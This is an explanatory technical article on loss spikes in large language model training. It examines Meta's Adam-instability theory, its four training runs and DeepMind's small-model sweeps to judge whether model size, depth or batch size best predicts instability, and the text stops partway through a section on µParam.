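# Model size, depth and batch size as predictors of instability in large-model training

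## What a loss spike is, and why size, depth and batch size are suspected

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a neural network's training loss, which measures how badly the network is predicting. A spike may last one step or several hundred, and the loss often falls back by itself. When it doesn't, engineers stop the run and return to a copy of the model saved before the spike, losing the computing time spent since that copy was saved.

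Loss spikes have drawn the most attention in the training of large language models. In 2022 Google reported them in PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Molybog, Albert and colleagues at Meta argued in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) that spikes are more likely in deep models trained with large batches. Large models tend to be deep and to be trained with large batches, so size, depth and batch size usually increase together.

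### A training step

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Large runs take many steps. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models released in November 2026, was trained for 450,000 steps.

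At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program computes the loss. For language models, the loss is the average, over the tokens in the batch, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% on the correct token, and a loss of 5.4 to less than 0.5%.

The program then computes the gradient, which has one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The optimiser uses the gradient to change each parameter in the direction that should lower the loss. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, η. Because the gradient is computed from one batch, it is only an estimate of the gradient over all the training data. A larger batch averages over more text and gives a less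 noisy estimate.

### Brief spikes, wide spikes and slow divergence

Loss is always a little noisy, so anyone who counts spikes needs a rule for what counts. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on a 70-billion-parameter model, scores each step against its recent past:

z = (current loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × typical deviation from that median)

The recent past is a trailing window of 1% of the run. The "typical deviation" is itself a median, so a few extreme values barely change it, and the factor 1.4826 makes it match a standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A step with z above 5 is a spike. *K2-Horizon* keeps this rule and groups neighbouring steps into episodes. An episode starts when z passes 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

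That rule is sensitive. One spike it flagged in the largest K2-Horizon model lasted a single step, with a loss of 1.07 instead of the usual 0.89, and training went on unaffected. In another spike in the same run, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It still hadn't returned to normal more than 400 steps after the spike began, when the team abandoned that stretch and resumed from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the run) about 2,100 steps before the spike. This is called a rollback.

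Several teams have found that how long a spike lasts matters more than how high it goes. The Ling Team at Ant Group (2025) reported in *Every FLOP Counts* that, in training a 290-billion-parameter model, short spikes did little harm, while long ones could damage both stability and the quality of the model. The K2 Team rolled back only for long spikes, because these sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks. The automatic monitor for the largest K2-Horizon model triggered a rollback only if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once during them, so the one-step spike above would not have triggered it. A count of spikes is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to count them, and a count of z-score episodes can't be compared directly with a count of spikes that forced a rollback.

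Slow divergence is a separate failure in which the loss drifts upward, or stops improving, over a long stretch and doesn't recover. The best-known study of it is *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023). According to a footnote, the paper is about slow divergence rather than loss spikes, which limits what its results can prove about spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "time-bomb spikes" for runs that look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate permanently, which is slow divergence despite the name.

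### Width, depth and size

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector of d numbers and passes that vector through L layers in sequence. The model's width is d (many papers call it the embedding dimension or hidden dimension), and its depth is L.

Width and depth together fix the number of parameters, N, which is what people mean by a model's size. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) does the count for one layer. A layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets tokens draw information from one another; it has three d × d matrices on the way in and one on the way out, which makes 4d² parameters. The second, the feed-forward network, expands the vector to four times its width and shrinks it again, which takes 4d² each way, or 8d². The layer therefore has 12d² parameters and the whole model has

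N ≈ 12 × L × d²

For a model with 36 layers of width 8,192, the square of the width is about 67 million. Twelve times that is 805 million parameters per layer, or 29 billion across all 36 layers. Molybog and colleagues label a model with these dimensions "30b". The formula leaves out small terms and the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors, so its estimate is normally slightly low.

A model's parameter count grows in proportion to its depth but with the square of its width. A model with 144 layers and width 4,096 has 29 billion parameters, the same as a model with 36 layers and width 8,192. A claim that "larger models spike more" could therefore be about either depth or width.

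The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, so it has both a total parameter count and a smaller active count per token. The Ling Team's larger model has 290 billion parameters, of which 28.8 billion are active for any one token.

### Counting a batch

Some papers give batch size as a number of sequences (also called samples), others as a number of tokens. The conversion is one multiplication:

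tokens per batch = sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

Counting batch size in sequences rather than tokens can change a comparison considerably. *K2-Horizon* compares its largest model with DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, or 63 million tokens. The K2-Horizon model used 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 34 million. DeepSeek's batch is nearly four times as large in sequences but less than twice as large in tokens.

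Laboratory experiments use much smaller batches. The default in Wortsman and colleagues is 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, which is 1/256 of the K2-Horizon batch. Meta's table of settings lists batch size only in samples, with 65,536 for the largest run. That would be 134 million tokens if each sample held 2,048 tokens and 537 million if each held 8,192.

### Adam, the usual optimiser

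Gradient descent uses one learning rate for all parameters, which works badly when some gradients are thousands of times larger than others. Most large runs use Adam instead, or its close variant AdamW, which also pulls the parameters gently towards zero (weight decay). For each parameter θ with gradient g at step t, Adam computes:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

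θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The first line keeps a running average of recent gradients, the first moment, which smooths out noise from batch to batch. The second keeps a running average of squared gradients, the second moment, which tracks how large this parameter's gradients have been. β₁ and β₂ set how far back the averages reach, roughly 10 steps for a value of 0.9, 20 for 0.95 and 1,000 for 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the first steps, and the third line corrects for that. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), the paper that introduced the method, explains this correction. The last line moves the parameter by the average gradient divided by the gradient's typical size, and ε prevents division by zero.

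*An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) lists Adam's original defaults as 0.9 for β₁, 0.999 for β₂ and 10⁻⁸ for ε. The Meta and K2-Horizon runs lowered β₂ to 0.95. β₂ matters for spikes because when gradients rise suddenly, the second moment lags behind and the divisor stays too small for a while.

Multiplying every gradient by a thousand leaves Adam's update the same, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. A parameter with a steady gradient therefore moves by about η per step, whatever the gradient's size, unless the gradient shrinks to near ε. With ε at 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ still produces 99% of the full step, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ produces half of it, and one of 10⁻¹⁰ produces 1%. Meta's theory of spikes relies on this range, where the size of the gradient affects the size of the update.

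### Why a step can overshoot

Training can also go wrong because the steps are too long for the shape of the loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, start from the simplest case, a single parameter x whose loss is a parabola, ½ax². The number a is the curvature: it says how quickly the slope changes as x moves. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

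xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηaxₜ = (1 − ηa) xₜ

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum at x = 0 by 1 − ηa. If ηa is below 1, the step stops short of the minimum. If ηa is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots the minimum but lands closer than it began. If ηa is above 2, each step lands farther away on the other side, so x swings back and forth with growing amplitude. Gradient descent is therefore unstable wherever the curvature exceeds 2/η.

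With many parameters, the steepest direction determines whether training is stable. The 2021 paper gives an example with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.09, the threshold is 22.2 and the error in the steep direction shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. At η = 0.11, the threshold is 18.2 and the same error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. Because the loss is proportional to the square of the error, the steep direction's contribution to the loss is 38 times larger after ten steps, even though the other direction is converging.

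The same threshold appears in real networks, even though their loss isn't a parabola. Cohen and colleagues trained small image classifiers on the whole training set at every step and tracked the steepest curvature, which climbed until it reached 2/η. In one run the loss kept falling after the crossing, because the swings were still tiny, and then spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then resumed falling, unevenly, instead of diverging. The parabola explains why the instability starts but not why training recovers, and it can't predict how high or how long a spike will be.

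This picture needs two corrections for Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by √v̂ + ε, so stability depends on the curvature after that division, called the preconditioned curvature. It also averages gradients, which damps oscillation. At the edge of stability the gradient flips sign at every step, and with β₁ = 0.9 the average of these alternating values is 1/19 of the latest one. The steps are therefore 19 times smaller than they would be without averaging, which raises the threshold from 2/η to 38/η. For any β₁, the threshold is (2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η).

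This derivation treats the second moment as fixed, but in real training it changes at every step. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with ordinary Adam on full batches to test whether the result still holds. The preconditioned curvature rose and then settled at about 38/η across a range of learning rates and β₂ values from 0.9 to 0.999. They saw similar effects with smaller batches, and these grew stronger as batch size increased. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives the same momentum factor and finds in a one-dimensional test that spikes occur when the preconditioned curvature crosses its limit.

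A made-up example shows how gradient scale can affect stability. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, Adam's stability threshold is 380,000. A parameter with curvature 0.1 and gradients of about 10⁻⁵ has a preconditioned curvature near 10,000, which is safe. If its gradients shrink to 10⁻⁷ while the curvature stays at 0.1, Adam divides by a much smaller number and the preconditioned curvature rises to roughly 900,000, well past the threshold. Anything that shrinks gradients without flattening the loss could in principle push a run towards a spike, and greater depth and larger batches may both do this.

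### PaLM, and the question it left

The spikes that started the discussion occurred in the largest PaLM model, which Chowdhery and colleagues at Google described in 2022. PaLM's optimiser was a modified Adafactor, a relative of Adam that also rescales each step by the size of past gradients. According to Molybog and colleagues, the Google team restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not recur. The skipped batches also caused no spike when the team fed them to the model later, so the original spikes depended on both the text and the state of the model and optimiser at that moment.

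Later papers differ on how often this happened. Molybog and colleagues write of "dozens" of spikes, while *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, reports roughly 20. The more exact figure is probably safer. Neither paper compares the 540-billion-parameter run with the smaller PaLM models, so they show that one very large model spiked, but not that its size was the reason.

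Spikes in the largest K2-Horizon run also depended on the training state. Near step 199,555, its loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. When training resumed from a checkpoint at step 199,500, the spike recurred at almost the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. The run got past that point only after a rollback to step 196,000, and new spikes then appeared a few hundred steps further on. The problem had been building up in the model or the optimiser for some time before it was visible in the loss.

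Based on such episodes, Meta's paper claimed that a run's risk of instability is related to its depth and batch size as well as its model size. If someone planning a run knows only these three things, which one best predicts the risk that it will become unstable?

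## Meta's four runs, from 7 to 546 billion parameters

Molybog and colleagues trained four language models with between 7 and 546 billion parameters. The largest spiked repeatedly and the two smallest didn't spike at all. From these runs they built a theory in which depth and batch size create the conditions for a spike, and they concluded that model size is the hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training) to watch.

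The team deliberately worked at full scale because a spike provoked in a small model may have a different cause from a spike in a large one, so a fix for the first may fail on the second. They also changed most of Google's set-up to find out whether something peculiar to it had caused Google's spikes. PaLM ran on TPUs, Google's own chips, while the Meta models ran on GPUs with different code and data. Meta replaced the modified Adafactor with AdamW, and used a different activation function (the nonlinear function inside each feed-forward block) and a different way of encoding each token's position. The largest model still spiked. At 65 billion parameters, the team also tried a second codebase and data similar to those behind LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of language models, and saw no significant differences.

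### Settings and outcomes

| Run | Layers | Width | Batch size (samples) | Learning rate | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 2,048 | about 10⁻⁴ | no spikes |
| 30B | 36 | 8,192 | 8,192 | about 10⁻⁴ | no spikes |
| 65B | 80 | 8,192 | 8,192 | about 6 × 10⁻⁵ | moderate |
| 546B | 108 | 20,480 | 65,536 | about 2 × 10⁻⁵ | many spikes |

All four runs used ε = 10⁻⁸, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The formula 12 × L × d² gives 6.4, 29, 64 and 544 billion parameters, close to the parameter counts in the models' names.

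The last column can't be more precise because Molybog and colleagues give no count of spikes and no rule for identifying one. They call the 65B run's instabilities moderate compared with the 546B run's. For the 546B run they plot perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and this makes spikes look taller. For example, a rise in loss from 0.9 to 5.4 is a rise in perplexity from 2.5 to 221. Most of the spikes on the plot subsided within about a dozen steps without intervention. The plot omits the worst spikes, which forced the team to skip batches.

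### What Adam does when successive gradients agree

The theory is about the ratio r = m/√v, the average gradient divided by its typical size. Adam's update, before multiplying by the learning rate, is u = m/(√v + ε). r and u differ noticeably only when the typical gradient size is near or below ε.

If a parameter's gradient is +1 or −1 at random on each step, its square is always 1, so √v is 1. With β₁ = 0.9, m averages roughly the last ten gradients, which mostly cancel, so its standard deviation is about 0.23. Across the millions of parameters in a layer, the ratios m/√v form a bell curve centred on zero.

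Now suppose the gradient is the same on every step. Then m equals g, √v equals the absolute value of g, and the ratio is exactly +1 or −1. A histogram of the layer's ratios has two peaks and almost nothing between them. (Molybog and colleagues put the peaks at ±0.92. Adam's standard rule gives ±1, but nothing in their argument depends on the difference.)

To cover the cases in between, they model each gradient as a fixed part, ±ρ, plus fresh noise of ±1. The histogram is a bell when ρ is much smaller than 1 and has two separate peaks when ρ is much larger than 1. When ρ is near 1, the peaks overlap. The overall size of the gradients doesn't matter as long as it stays well above ε.

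Averaging over a batch of b independent samples reduces the noise in a gradient estimate by a factor of √b. The 546B run's batch had 32 times as many samples as the 7B run's, so with everything else equal its noise would be 5.7 times smaller and its ρ 5.7 times larger. Molybog and colleagues argue, without giving numbers, that a very large batch gives nearly the same gradient estimate each time, as long as the parameters haven't moved much.

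They then looked for the two shapes in their own models. When the loss was falling normally, the updates in the layers they plotted had bell-shaped distributions that were very similar across models and training steps. When the loss stalled or diverged, some layers of the larger models had two peaks, though most layers kept their bell shape. The number of two-peaked layers in the larger models grew as training went on, while the team found none in the 7B and 30B models. This is their most direct evidence that something inside the models changes with scale, but it can't separate the effect of depth from that of batch size.

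Molybog and colleagues explain why two peaks should be dangerous by starting from a reason Adam works well. On the parabola ½ax², the gradient is ax. If recent values of x have been scattered around the minimum at a typical distance σ, the typical gradient size is aσ, and Adam divides the gradient by it to get x/σ. The curvature a cancels, so the step is proportional to the distance from the minimum, as it is in Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. But when the gradient barely changes from step to step, the division leaves only its sign. Every parameter in the layer then takes a full-sized step, whether its gradient is large or tiny.

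Molybog and colleagues go further and say that in high dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to its own sign, so the update hardly points downhill. This is wrong for a gradient with normally distributed entries. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign is then about √(2/π), or 0.80, so the angle stays near 37 degrees however high the dimension. The claim would hold if a handful of entries were much larger than all the others. The paper doesn't show that this happened in Meta's runs, and the derivation of the safe learning rate below doesn't depend on the claim.

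### From a frozen layer to a loss spike

Two-peaked ratios don't cause trouble straight away, because ε can hide them. Molybog and colleagues describe a sequence with nine stages, which comes down to the following:

1. Training is healthy. Gradients are well above ε and vary from step to step, and both r and u form bells.
2. In some layers, usually early ones that have already learned useful features, the gradients shrink far below ε.
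3. These layers stop moving. Adam now divides their average gradient by ε instead of by its own typical size, so u collapses to a narrow spike at zero.
4. Successive gradients in the frozen layers become alike, because the parameters no longer change and because the large batch removes most of the noise.
5. The ratio r in those layers turns two-peaked. Nothing shows in the loss, because ε still holds the actual updates near zero.
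6. The rest of the model keeps learning. Eventually a batch comes along for which the frozen early features are wrong, and the gradients there jump above ε. The update u suddenly takes on the two-peaked shape of r, and the whole layer makes large moves at once. This damages the model, which makes the next gradients larger still, and a chain reaction follows.
7. The gradients now swing widely, so successive ones no longer agree. The bell shape returns, the layer relearns its features, and the loss usually falls back.

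Depth matters at the second stage. Gradients pass back through all the later layers before they reach the early ones, and they can shrink on the way. A deeper model has more layers in which this can happen. This is the classical vanishing-gradient problem, and Molybog and colleagues think their observation is probably related to it.

The sixth stage depends on how sharply Adam responds to gradients near ε. For a steady gradient, the update is g/(|g| + ε), whose slope at zero is 1/ε, or 100 million. If the gradient grows from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷, the update grows from 1% to 91% of a full step. A gradient change that would have almost no effect in an ordinary layer can therefore bring a frozen layer back to nearly full-size updates.

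The evidence for the sequence comes from the 546B model, where the team plotted the gradient norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of every layer at every step around two spikes. Early layers had norms orders of magnitude smaller than later ones, though the norm didn't shrink steadily from layer to layer. Four layers had norms well below 10⁻⁸ and had effectively stopped learning. If one of these were a single 20,480 × 20,480 weight matrix, a typical gradient entry would be under 5 × 10⁻¹³, and Adam would move the corresponding weight by less than 0.005% of a full step.

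Just before each spike, the gradients of the early layers grew and those of the other layers shrank. On the next step, gradients rose in the layers where they had been persistently below ε, and the perplexity climbed. The early layers' gradients stayed high throughout the spike and shrank again only after the loss had recovered. The early layers' gradients jumped one step before the perplexity did, which fits the theory, but this evidence comes from only two spikes in one model.

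The team also examined the embedding layer at three points late in the same run. At step 150,000, after a spike had subsided, the distributions of u and r were far apart, as expected when ε hides the ratio. At step 150,250, as a new spike began, they nearly coincided. By step 150,500 that spike had ended, but the loss had levelled off instead of dropping back. The theory doesn't explain why only some spikes recover. Molybog and colleagues guess that the early features change more drastically in the spikes that don't recover.

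Their account does explain why Google's trick of skipping batches worked. Skipping removes the unusual batch that would have caused the frozen layer to start updating again. The same batch does no harm if it is used later, when r has its bell shape again. They add that skipping works well only earlier in training, because spikes become more frequent once the gradients of most layers have fallen below ε. They also saw r change from two peaks to one and back with no spike, when the gradients grew slightly but stayed under ε. A two-peaked r is therefore a warning sign, but often no spike follows.

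Gradients can also vanish in much smaller models. Wortsman and colleagues saw them fall to around ε at high learning rates, and *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* shows them shrinking in some layers before a spike in a model with 187 million parameters. If gradients can shrink this way at that size, parameter count alone can't be what starts the sequence.

### The argument that the safe learning rate falls as 1/n

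Depth and batch size both affect stability through the condition of the gradients. The parameter count, which Molybog and colleagues write as n, has a separate role in estimating how small the learning rate must be once a layer has turned two-peaked.

For a small step, the change in loss is approximately

change in loss ≈ −η (g · u) + ½ η² (uᵀHu)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of curvature, where H, the Hessian, is the n × n table of second derivatives of the loss. In the two-peaked state, every entry of u is about +1 or −1, with the same sign as the gradient. The product g · u is then the sum of the absolute gradients, or n times their average ḡ. The curvature term uᵀHu is n times λ, the curvature in the direction of u. The loss falls only if

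η < 2ḡ / λ

The explicit n cancels, so the limit depends on model size only if ḡ or λ does. Molybog and colleagues assume that ḡ stays constant and λ grows in proportion to n, which makes the safe learning rate fall as 1/n.

They had no measurements of how λ changes as models grow, so they use a random matrix as a stand-in for the Hessian. They reason that the direction of u has no particular relationship to the Hessian, so λ should be a typical eigenvalue (the curvature along one of the matrix's natural axes). Late in training the model should be near a minimum, where curvature is positive, so they model the Hessian as the square of a symmetric matrix of independent random numbers. The average eigenvalue of such a square grows in proportion to n. They also assume that the entries of the Hessian and the gradient are of the same order of magnitude.

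These assumptions are inconsistent. The average eigenvalue of any matrix equals the average of its diagonal entries. Squaring a symmetric 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of +1s and −1s gives a matrix whose diagonal entries are each a sum of 1,000 ones, so its average eigenvalue is 1,000. That is the growth the argument relies on, but the diagonal entries are then also 1,000, not of order 1. If the Hessian's diagonal entries stayed the same size as the gradient's entries, the average eigenvalue would stay constant and the safe learning rate wouldn't depend on n.

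So the 1/n result requires each parameter's own curvature to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the model, and Molybog and colleagues give no evidence that it does. The safe learning rate could still fall sharply with size if the update lined up with an unusually steep direction, but their derivation assumes that the update doesn't.

It is also unclear which parameters n should count. The derivation assumes that every parameter in the model is in the two-peaked state, but in the 546B run most layers weren't. If only one layer is affected, n should arguably be that layer's parameter count, 12d², which depends on width and not on depth. The 30B and 65B models have layers of the same size, so on this reading the 1/n argument can't explain why only the 65B run was unstable.

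Meta's learning rates did not fall in proportion to 1/n. Scaling down from 10⁻⁴ at 7 billion parameters would give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at 546 billion, but the team used a rate about 16 times higher. Molybog and colleagues say that 1/n is unrealistic for large-scale training. This is consistent with their formula, since the limit applies only when successive gradients agree, and they argue that training diverges when this happens. However, the success of most training steps in these runs therefore can't confirm the formula.

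### The claim about model size

Molybog and colleagues conclude that model size should be "the crucial hyper-parameter" for how prone a run is to these instabilities, because it is "tightly bound to the model depth and the batch size". This wording describes a correlation. Their theory links spikes to vanishing gradients and to batch size, and model size is a useful predictor because, in practice, larger models are deeper and trained with larger batches.

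On this reading, someone who knows only a run's size can predict instability well by assuming that its designers followed the usual habits. Depth and batch size should be better predictors when they are known, unless size has an effect of its own. The paper's only argument for such an effect is the 1/n argument. Under the paper's theory, a large model with few layers and a small batch should be fairly safe.

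### What the four runs can tell apart

The claim is easier to test by looking at how much each factor changed from one run to the next.

| Step up | Layers | Width | Batch size | Parameters | Learning rate | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B to 30B | × 1.1 | × 2 | × 4 | × 4.5 | unchanged | none in either |
| 30B to 65B | × 2.2 | unchanged | unchanged | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | none, then moderate |
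| 65B to 546B | × 1.35 | × 2.5 | × 8 | × 8.4 | × 0.33 | moderate, then many spikes |

The step from 30B to 65B is the most informative. Width and batch size stayed fixed, so neither can explain why instability appeared. The learning rate went down, which Molybog and colleagues report helps both in theory and in practice, so if anything the 65B run should have been more stable. That leaves depth, which rose from 36 layers to 80, and the parameter count, which rose by the same factor because the width was fixed.

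From 7B to 30B, the parameter count grew by a factor of 4.5 and the batch by a factor of 4, but the model gained only four layers and no spikes appeared. Instability did appear after a proportionally smaller increase, from 29 to 64 billion parameters, made entirely by adding layers. This favours depth as the predictor, though spikes might instead begin at some size in that range, however the parameters are added.

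All the factors changed between the 65B and 546B runs, so comparing those two runs can't show which factor matters most. No pair of runs isolates batch size either, because it rose every time the width did. The only support for the batch-size part of the theory is therefore its mechanism.

Even the comparison between the 30B and 65B models calls for some caution, because it rests on one run at each size, judged by eye. Meta's table of settings also omits the length of each run. This matters because spikes became more frequent late in training, and a longer run is more likely to reach that stage. Two runs of different depth might also differ in stability because of their training data. In smaller experiments, the team found that high-quality text with little variety could reduce the number of layers with vanishing gradients to zero.

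Large size alone doesn't make training unstable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a later Meta run, with 405 billion parameters, that had few loss spikes and none that required intervention. It used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, four times that of the 546B run. Its batch started at 4 million tokens, to keep early training stable, and rose in two steps to 16 million. If each sample in the 546B run held 2,048 tokens, that run's batch was eight times as large as Llama 3's largest. The smaller batch may explain why Llama 3 trained more stably, as Meta's 2023 theory would suggest, but the two projects differed in too many ways to attribute the improvement to it.

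### Remedies that follow from the theory

If the mechanism is right, anything that keeps the early layers' weights changing, or keeps their gradients different from one step to the next, should prevent spikes. Molybog and colleagues list several such remedies but tested few of them.

Smaller batches are the most relevant to their main claim. They expect smaller batches to make spikes less frequent by adding noise to the gradient, but also to slow training on large clusters. They report no run that tried this. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani, Azumah and colleagues (2025) found instead that spikes came earlier with smaller batches in models of molecules.

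Lowering ε would keep layers with tiny gradients from freezing, but Molybog and colleagues warn that this works poorly with the low-precision arithmetic that large runs use to save time. They suggest setting ε to zero and skipping the update wherever v is zero, because in their data the ratio m/√v never exceeded the order of 1 and was undefined only where both m and v were zero. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* reports the opposite intervention: in a small network, raising ε to 0.1 just as a spike began removed it. Lowering ε addresses an earlier stage, when a layer might freeze, while raising it limits the damage once updates have become too large.

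Reducing β₁ and β₂ makes Adam average gradients over fewer steps, because β multiplies the old average in their update rule, as in standard Adam. They mistakenly suggest reducing both to average over more steps, so that the gradients would have to agree for longer before two peaks formed.

Lowering β₂ may still be good advice for another reason. In the 187-million-parameter model of *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, spikes became less frequent as β₂ fell, because the second moment could catch up with rising gradients sooner. But lowering β₁ at the same time could undo the benefit. In *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, Tang, Chen and Liu (2026) found that the line 1 − β₂ = C(1 − β₁) separates spiky runs from calm ones, where C is a constant that depends on the task and model. If runs with lower β₂ are on the calm side, then lowering β₁ moves a run back towards the spiky side.

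The remedy closest to the theory is to monitor the distribution of r. A statistical test can measure how far the distribution departs from a single peak, and the training program could lower ε or reset the optimiser's averages whenever the shape changes. In initial experiments with high-precision arithmetic, this kept two peaks from forming. Molybog and colleagues don't say whether it also reduced the number of spikes.

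### Whether Adam is to blame

Molybog and colleagues blame Adam because it was the one element common to all the large training runs they knew of. Adam was only loosely common to them, since PaLM used Adafactor, a relative of Adam. They acknowledge that a comparison is missing. Confirming or refuting their view would require training a similar model with a different algorithm, such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on batches of data.

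Small experiments give some evidence that Adam contributes to instability. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* shows that on the parabola ½x², plain gradient descent converges smoothly, while Adam makes progress and then spikes, even at learning rates far smaller than gradient descent could tolerate. But in a two-layer network fitted to a curve, gradient descent also spiked twice, while Adam spiked seven times at a lower learning rate. Chen and colleagues used SGD with momentum for the output layer only and AdamW for the rest of the model, which prevented late divergences in models of up to 404 million parameters. These results make Adam a likely contributor at small scale, though the loss can also spike under plain gradient descent.

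A comparison closer to Meta's scale involves Muon, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole instead of parameter by parameter. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Musec*, describe loss spikes as a known weakness of Muon too. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 3 trillion tokens, and only the AdamW run spiked in the stretch of training that the paper enlarges, even though the Muon runs used batches two and three times as large.

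## Google DeepMind's small-model sweeps: width, depth and batch size varied separately

Meta's runs cost too much to repeat with one setting changed at a time. Later in 2023, Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind did that experiment on much smaller models, using very high learning rates to make them unstable. Adding layers made training more sensitive to the learning rate than widening the layers did, and batch size made almost no difference. These are early results. Papers from 2025 and 2026 support the finding on depth but show that it depends on how the model is built.

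### The set-up

A learning rate that works for one model sometimes fails when the model is enlarged and its other settings stay the same. Wortsman and colleagues asked whether a small model would fail in the same way if they raised its learning rate far enough. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) later reported that larger models failed earlier in training at a fixed learning rate of 0.001, which fits this idea.

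The DeepMind models are transformers similar to GPT-2, with at most 4.8 billion parameters. By default, each model trains on web text for 100,000 steps, with 256 sequences of 512 tokens per batch, or about 13 billion tokens in total. The optimiser is AdamW with the same β₁, β₂ and ε as in Meta's runs. The learning rate rises to its peak over the first 5,000 steps (the warm-up) and then falls along a cosine curve.

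The default models also have two safeguards. Query-key normalisation keeps attention scores from growing too large. The z-loss, a small penalty added to the training loss, stops the model's output scores from drifting away from proper log-probabilities.

For each design, the team trained models at seven peak learning rates: 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Even the lowest is 15 times the rate Meta used for its 546-billion-parameter model.

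### Learning-rate sensitivity

To compare designs, the team reduced each set of seven runs to one number:

sensitivity = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss on held-out text after training with peak learning rate η, ℓ* is the best of the seven losses, and ℓ₀ is the loss before training. The formula takes the smaller of ℓ(η) and ℓ₀ so that a run whose loss explodes counts no worse than an untrained model. With a vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, a model that assigns every token equal probability has a loss of ln(32,101), or about 10.4.

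Suppose the first six runs end with losses of 3.2, 3.0, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, and the run at 0.3 diverges. The best loss is 2.9, so the first six penalties are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The diverged run counts as a loss of 10.4, so its penalty is 7.5. The penalties total 8.7, so the sensitivity is 8.7 / 7, or 1.24. If the last run had instead reached a loss of 3.6, the sensitivity would be 0.27.

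A single failed run can therefore dominate the result, and sensitivity mostly reflects how many of the seven learning rates are too high for the model. It doesn't measure the probability of a spike, and a model with high sensitivity may train well at its best rate. A low score can also mislead, because a model that learned nothing at any rate would score zero. Wortsman and colleagues advise reading sensitivity alongside the full curves of loss against learning rate.

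Another difficulty is that the range of seven learning rates is fixed. If the best rate falls as a model grows, more of the seven will be too high, and the model's sensitivity will rise even if its curve has only shifted. The team recommends moving the range when this happens, but judged that most of its own models were too small to need this change.

### Depth against width

When Wortsman and colleagues enlarged their models in the usual way, making them both deeper and wider, sensitivity rose with size. To find out which change was responsible, they varied depth at a fixed width of 512, and width at a fixed depth of 6 layers. They gave the wider models proportionally more attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), so each head stayed the same size.

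A model with 6 layers of width 512 has about 19 million parameters by the formula 12 × L × d². A model with ten times as many parameters needs either 60 layers at that width or a width of about 1,600 with 6 layers. Sensitivity rose with both depth and width, but faster with depth.

The result agrees with the most informative step in Meta's table, from 36 layers to 80 at constant width, where instability first appeared. This isn't a reason to avoid depth, because at the largest size the team tested, the deeper model reached a lower loss than the wider one at its best learning rate. A model that was made both deeper and wider did better than either.

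### µParam: lowering the learning rate as layers widen

A model's width affects which learning rate suits it, and µParam (maximal update parametrization) is meant to cancel this effect. Its core rule is to multiply the learning rate of each linear layer by a base width divided by the layer's actual width. With a base width of 256, a layer of width 1,024 trains at a quarter of the nominal rate. An engineer can then tune the learning rate on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and reuse it on a wide one.

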